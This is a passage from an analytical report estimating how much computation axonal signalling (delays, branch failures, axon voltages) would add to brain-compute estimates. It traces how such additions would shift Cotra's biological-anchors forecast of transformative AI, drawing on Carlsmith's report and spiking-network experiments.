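| Length constant | 303 µm | 907 µm |
| Greatest distance with a gain of at least 5% | 836 µm | 3,124 µm |
| Presynaptic sites with a gain of at least 5% | 31.4% | 36% |

Three millimetres is far enough to reach other brain regions in a rat. But the share of synapses affected barely rose, probably because the side branches carrying them stayed unmyelinated and the voltage faded quickly there. The share also depends on where the branches are, and Zbili and Debanne added the four most distant ones themselves. Brief voltage changes would not spread nearly as far. In an experiment Zbili and Debanne cite on the same type of cell, the length constant was about 1,000 micrometres for a voltage change lasting 200 milliseconds, but only 120 micrometres for one lasting 10 milliseconds. Their simulation makes long-range effects plausible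 for slow voltage changes, but it doesn't test whether those effects would improve performance on any task.

### Do changing delays outperform fixed ones?

Engineers have trained spiking neural networks, artificial networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, to measure how much delays improve performance. Bouhadjar and Neftci (2026), in *Sparse Axonal and Dendritic Delays Enable Competitive SNNs for Keyword Classification*, trained networks with three layers of 512 neurons to recognise spoken commands. In one version every connection had its own delay, while in another each neuron had one delay for all its outgoing connections, as if its signal reached every target at the same moment. Training set the delays, which then stayed fixed.

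Bai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Dynamic Axonal Delay for Spiking Neural Networks*, let the delays change with activity. Each neuron's delay was the sum of a fixed part and a shift that grew when many neurons in its layer had recently fired. The table gives the results on two standard tests, Spiking Speech Commands (SSC) and Google Speech Commands (GSC). It also includes SiLIF, a network without delays whose neurons have richer internal dynamics.

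| Network | Accuracy, SSC | Accuracy, GSC | Memory for SSC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay for each connection (Bouhadjar and Neftci) | 81.2% | 95.8% | 8 million |
| Fixed delay for each neuron (Bouhadjar and Neftci) | 80.97% | 95.58% | 48,000 |
| Delay that shifts with activity (Bai and colleagues) | 80.69% | 95.58% | Not given |
| No delays, richer neurons (SiLIF) | 82.03% | 95.25% | 2,000 |

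One delay per neuron did almost as well as one per connection, with less than a hundredth of the memory. SiLIF did even better on SSC without any delays, though it divided each recording into three times as many time steps. A delay stores recent input, and other kinds of memory can do the same job. *Delays in Spiking Neural Networks* (Karilanova, Dey and Özçelikkale, 2025) treats delays as memory by representing them as extra variables inside each neuron, and its networks match other delay-based ones on a spoken-digit test.

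These results provide little evidence about millisecond timing in the cortex. Bouhadjar and Neftci's networks work in steps of 10 milliseconds, so they can't register a change of 1 millisecond. Their best SSC network with one delay per neuron allowed delays of up to 140 milliseconds, about three times the longest that Izhikevich lists for cortical axons. Bouhadjar and Neftci also doubt that the speech tests make full use of what delays can do.

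Bai and colleagues report that their changing delays improve accuracy, but their results are no better than Bouhadjar and Neftci's with fixed delays. This comparison is the closest available test of history-dependence, but it is weak because the two teams trained their networks separately, and other differences could hide a benefit. The changing delays also depend on the activity of a whole layer, whereas a real axon slows because of its own spikes.

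History-dependence might still be useful for something other than timing. Alcami and El Hady describe a pressure-sensing neuron in the leech whose spikes fail to enter some branches, so its target cells receive different signals. Such failures could direct an axon's output according to how much it has been firing. But none of these models includes a task that requires this, or one that a network with fixed delays cannot perform. A proper test would use a task that requires millisecond precision and compare two networks that differ only in whether each axon's delay or failures depend on its own past spikes.

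## What axons would add to the estimates and forecasts

Without such a test, anyone estimating the brain's computing power has to judge how much to allow for axons. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith allowed nothing, though he was less sure of this than of most of his choices.

### The case for adding nothing

Carlsmith discusses axons in a short subsection called "Other forms of axon signaling". He gives four examples of signalling that goes beyond an all-or-none spike from the cell body:

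- The height and duration of a spike can vary, which changes how much transmitter it releases.
- Voltage changes too small to set off a spike can also alter release.
- Some neurons, including some in early sensory systems and in invertebrates, release transmitter continuously, in amounts that follow their voltage.
- In slices, spikes can start in the axon without any input from the cell body or dendrites.

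The list leaves out spikes that slow down in busy axons and spikes that fail at forks. The main text on synapses doesn't mention them either, though it covers other complications, such as random transmitter release and the opening and closing of channels on the receiving cell. So Carlsmith's case for adding nothing covers changes in a spike's strength, but not changes in when or whether it arrives.

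Most of the studies he looked at showed that an effect can be produced in a dish, not that it is widespread in living brains and matters for a task. Some effects needed minutes of spiking or a voltage raised for up to several seconds. He also found it unclear how many kinds of neuron can use small voltage changes in this way, since they fade along the axon. But he looked only briefly, and notes that evidence from living animals is rare for any mechanism. His main reason is that "the field doesn't seem to treat it as central".

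The field's lack of interest is weak evidence about axons, even if it is sensible for a non-specialist to defer to the field in general. Neuroscientists study what they can record, and thin axons are among the hardest parts of a neuron to record from. Carlsmith allows that the field's priorities may reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of its tools. His other reasons for leaving mechanisms out also don't apply well to axons. He discounts blood flow and many chemical signals partly because they are slow or act on whole groups of cells. Axonal effects act at individual synapses, as his summary table notes, and some take only milliseconds.

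"I don't feel very informed or clear about this one," he writes. Later he lists ways in which his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s could be too low. Of the mechanisms he left out, he thinks the prominent candidates for adding a lot of computation are neuromodulators (chemicals that regulate groups of neurons) and glia (the brain cells that are not neurons). But he is most uncertain about his arguments on axons and on gap junctions, which connect cells electrically. He suggests that someone investigate in more detail how much computation axon signalling requires, and his own figures are enough for a first attempt.

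### The cost of each effect

The compute estimates below are this report's own. They combine Carlsmith's counts of neurons, synapses and spikes with an assumed 10 FLOPs per update, enough for a few multiplications and additions. The last row instead uses his figure of about 1e6 FLOP/s for running one Hodgkin-Huxley model.

| What the model calculates | Calculation | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One delay per neuron, at each spike | 1e11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10 | 1e12 |
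| A delay, failure or change in strength for each spike at each synapse | 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second × 10 | 1e14 to 1e16 |
| One axon voltage per neuron, every millisecond | 1e11 × 1,000 × 10 | 1e15 |
| 100 axon voltages per neuron, every millisecond | 1e11 × 100 × 1,000 × 10 | 1e17 |
| One voltage per terminal, every millisecond | 1e14 to 1e15 terminals × 1,000 × 10 | 1e18 to 1e19 |
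| 100 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per axon | 1e11 × 100 × 1e6 | 1e19 |

The first row covers the case where activity slows the whole axon, which would add a thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15. The second row covers effects that differ between synapses, and its figure also fits within his range. His high figure of 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse includes 40 for the receiving cell's channels, which leaves about 60 for anything he missed.

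Failures at forks also belong in the second row, because of an argument that Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, made about dendrites. A dendrite is a branching tree, so it can't perform more separate operations on sums of its inputs than it has inputs. Similar reasoning applies to an axon. If it splits in two at every fork, it has one fewer fork than it has terminals, so checking every fork takes no more computation than checking every terminal. When a spike fails at a fork, the model can skip everything beyond it.

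Voltages require more computation because they change between spikes. One extra voltage per neuron would double the central estimate if the model had to update it every millisecond. But the potassium channels that widen spikes take at least 120 milliseconds to respond, so an update every 10 milliseconds would probably be enough, and would add 1e14 FLOP/s. The figure of 100 voltages represents an axon 5 centimetres long, the longest that Radivojevic and colleagues traced, with one voltage for each half-millimetre, which is roughly the length constant in human cortex. Updating all 100 every millisecond would take 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

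Only the last two rows exceed 1e17. They could go higher if axons were modelled with compartments as short as those in older detailed models, which Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, said were tens of micrometres long. At 50 micrometres each, a 5-centimetre axon needs 1,000 compartments, and the total reaches 1e20.

Even a rare effect can add a lot of computation if a model has to update it at every time step. Carlsmith makes this point about gap junctions, which might have to be updated this way. With steps of a millisecond and one spike per second at ordinary synapses, gap junctions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than synapses for their updates not to outnumber the spikes through synapses. Likewise, if one terminal in a thousand needed its own voltage, a model of the entire brain would have as many voltage updates as spikes through synapses.

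Three findings together would justify a separate voltage for every terminal. First, terminals in most neurons would need to have voltages of their own, rather than a weakened copy of the cell body's. Trigo describes such terminals in Purkinje cells, but that is a single cell type, studied in culture. Second, the voltages would have to change between spikes in ways that no formula could reconstruct when the next spike arrived. Third, the differences between terminals would have to matter for some task. Justifying the Hodgkin-Huxley row would take even more evidence, because the row assumes that there is no shortcut for computing the spike itself. The equation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the lobster axon is such a shortcut, at least for delays.

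Energy use is another reason to doubt the largest figures. Carlsmith treats energy as a loose guide to computation when he considers learning. He also cites an estimate that spikes use 16% of the cortex's energy and synaptic processes 44%. If axons needed 1e19 FLOP/s and synapses at most 1e17, axons would do at least a hundred times as much computation as synapses with about a third of the energy they use. That would be odd, though Carlsmith warns that a process can use little energy and still take enormous computing power to model in detail.

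Carlsmith's functional method, which scales up from artificial systems, avoids the problem of omitted mechanisms because whatever axons contribute to vision is already reflected in how well people see. He starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, and guesses how much of the visual cortex does comparable work. His results run from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. To get well above 1e17, he has to assume that the classifier has only about 0.1% of the FLOPs needed to match 1% of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. An estimate near 1e19 would require about 0.001%. He admits that these inputs are largely invented, and that it may not be meaningful to ask what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces. The method therefore doesn't suggest that axons add a large amount of computation, but it can't rule that out.

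FLOP/s also don't measure memory. Storing a separate delay for every synapse, at one byte each, would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Carlsmith calculates that storing the synapses' strengths at one byte each would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips, so storing the delays as well would double that. Storing one delay per neuron instead would add only about three chips. The extra resources needed for fixed delays are therefore almost entirely memory, and the amount depends on whether synapses on the same axon can share a value.

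### From the brain to the forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It considers six hypotheses about how much computation the training would take. The weights and medians below come from a summary by the research group Epoch AI. The last column is calculated from Cotra's formula, with one exponent set to 0.8.

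| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Effect of a tenfold rise in the brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 1e32 | 63-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 63-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 1e37 | 63-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 1e33 | Tenfold |
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | Tenfold |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | None |

Five of Cotra's six anchors, with 80% of the weight, depend on the human brain's FLOP/s. The sixth, the evolution anchor, has 10% of the weight. For this anchor, Cotra adds up the computation of every animal since the first neurons, assuming that the average ancestor had the FLOP/s of a nematode worm. She reserves the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

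For the neural-network anchors, Cotra uses the formula

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It ranges from one subjective second to several years. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K and α determine how the amount of training data grows with P.

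Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's. She raises it to 1e16 for F, to allow for how sophisticated AI designs seemed in 2020. She then sets P at about a thirtieth of F, or 3e14, a ratio based on existing neural networks. An error in the brain estimate therefore affects both F and P. If both rise tenfold and α is 0.8, training takes about 63 times as much computation (10 × 10^0.8).

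The length of the resulting delay depends on how fast "effective compute" grows, which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate has since been 10.7-fold a year.

| Rise in the brain estimate | Rise in training FLOP | Delay at 3.6-fold a year | Delay at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
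| 10% (adding 1e14) | 1.2-fold | 2 months | 1 month |
| Twofold (adding 1e15) | 3.5-fold | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| Tenfold (adding about 1e16) | 63-fold | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000-fold (adding 1e19) | 16 million-fold | 12.9 years | 7.0 years |

The choice of α makes little difference. For a tenfold rise, values of α from 0.6 to 1 give delays of 2.9 to 3.6 years at the slower rate. The growth rate matters more, and Cotra expected it to fall after 2025. According to Epoch AI, her forecast then has spending doubling every two years, the price of computation halving about every 2.5 years, and algorithms doubling in efficiency every two to three years. Combined, these trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, which would lengthen the delay for a tenfold rise to 4.6 years.

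These delays are probably too long, because they assume that P rises with F. Cotra's figure for P is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain, and axonal effects don't add synapses. If axonal effects add operations but little for the brain to learn, P should stay the same. A tenfold rise in F then means training needs only ten times as much compute, and the delay falls to 1.8 years at the rate Cotra expected, or one year at the measured rate.

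### Whether AI needs anything like an axon

Developers don't have to simulate neurons to build AI, and Cotra doesn't assume they will. Carlsmith also points out that whether a system resembles a brain doesn't matter for forecasting AI. The behavior of axons may therefore seem irrelevant.

Axonal computation matters to Cotra's forecast even if nobody ever builds an artificial axon, because Cotra uses the brain's FLOP/s as an anchor for how much useful computation human-level ability takes. If axons do some of that computation, an artificial network has to do equivalent work, perhaps by completely different means, and leaving out the axons' share makes the anchor too low.

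But this reply only justifies counting the operations needed to reproduce the useful part of what axons do, using the most efficient method that works. An estimate based on a hundred Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per axon instead counts the operations needed to simulate the tissue. In the speech tests described earlier, a network without delays did about as well as networks with them. The reply therefore supports allowing a few operations per spike, but gives almost no support to 1e19 FLOP/s.

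### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that 2050 was no longer plausible. By then most estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander thinks Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200%. Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later work found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy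 ones, where researchers have already made the simple gains. Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

John Crox, whose 2025 review supplied the growth rates Alexander uses, put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten also reports that the forecast barely changes if the only anchor is a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

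An error in a growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the brain estimate. The annual growth factor of effective compute was about three times what Cotra expected. In less than four years, that difference exceeds the 63-fold increase from a tenfold error in the brain estimate, and over six years it grows to about 700-fold.

More efficient algorithms would bring the forecast date forward. Cotra's medians for the neural-network anchors run from about 1e31 to 1e38 operations, but they assume the algorithms of 2020. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e26 operations in 2026. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, that training run would be equivalent to about 7e28 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the lifetime anchor's median, but less than a hundredth of the lowest neural-network median.

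If a model trained with that much computation turned out to be transformative in Cotra's sense, the neural-network anchors would have been too high, and a larger allowance for axons would have increased the error.
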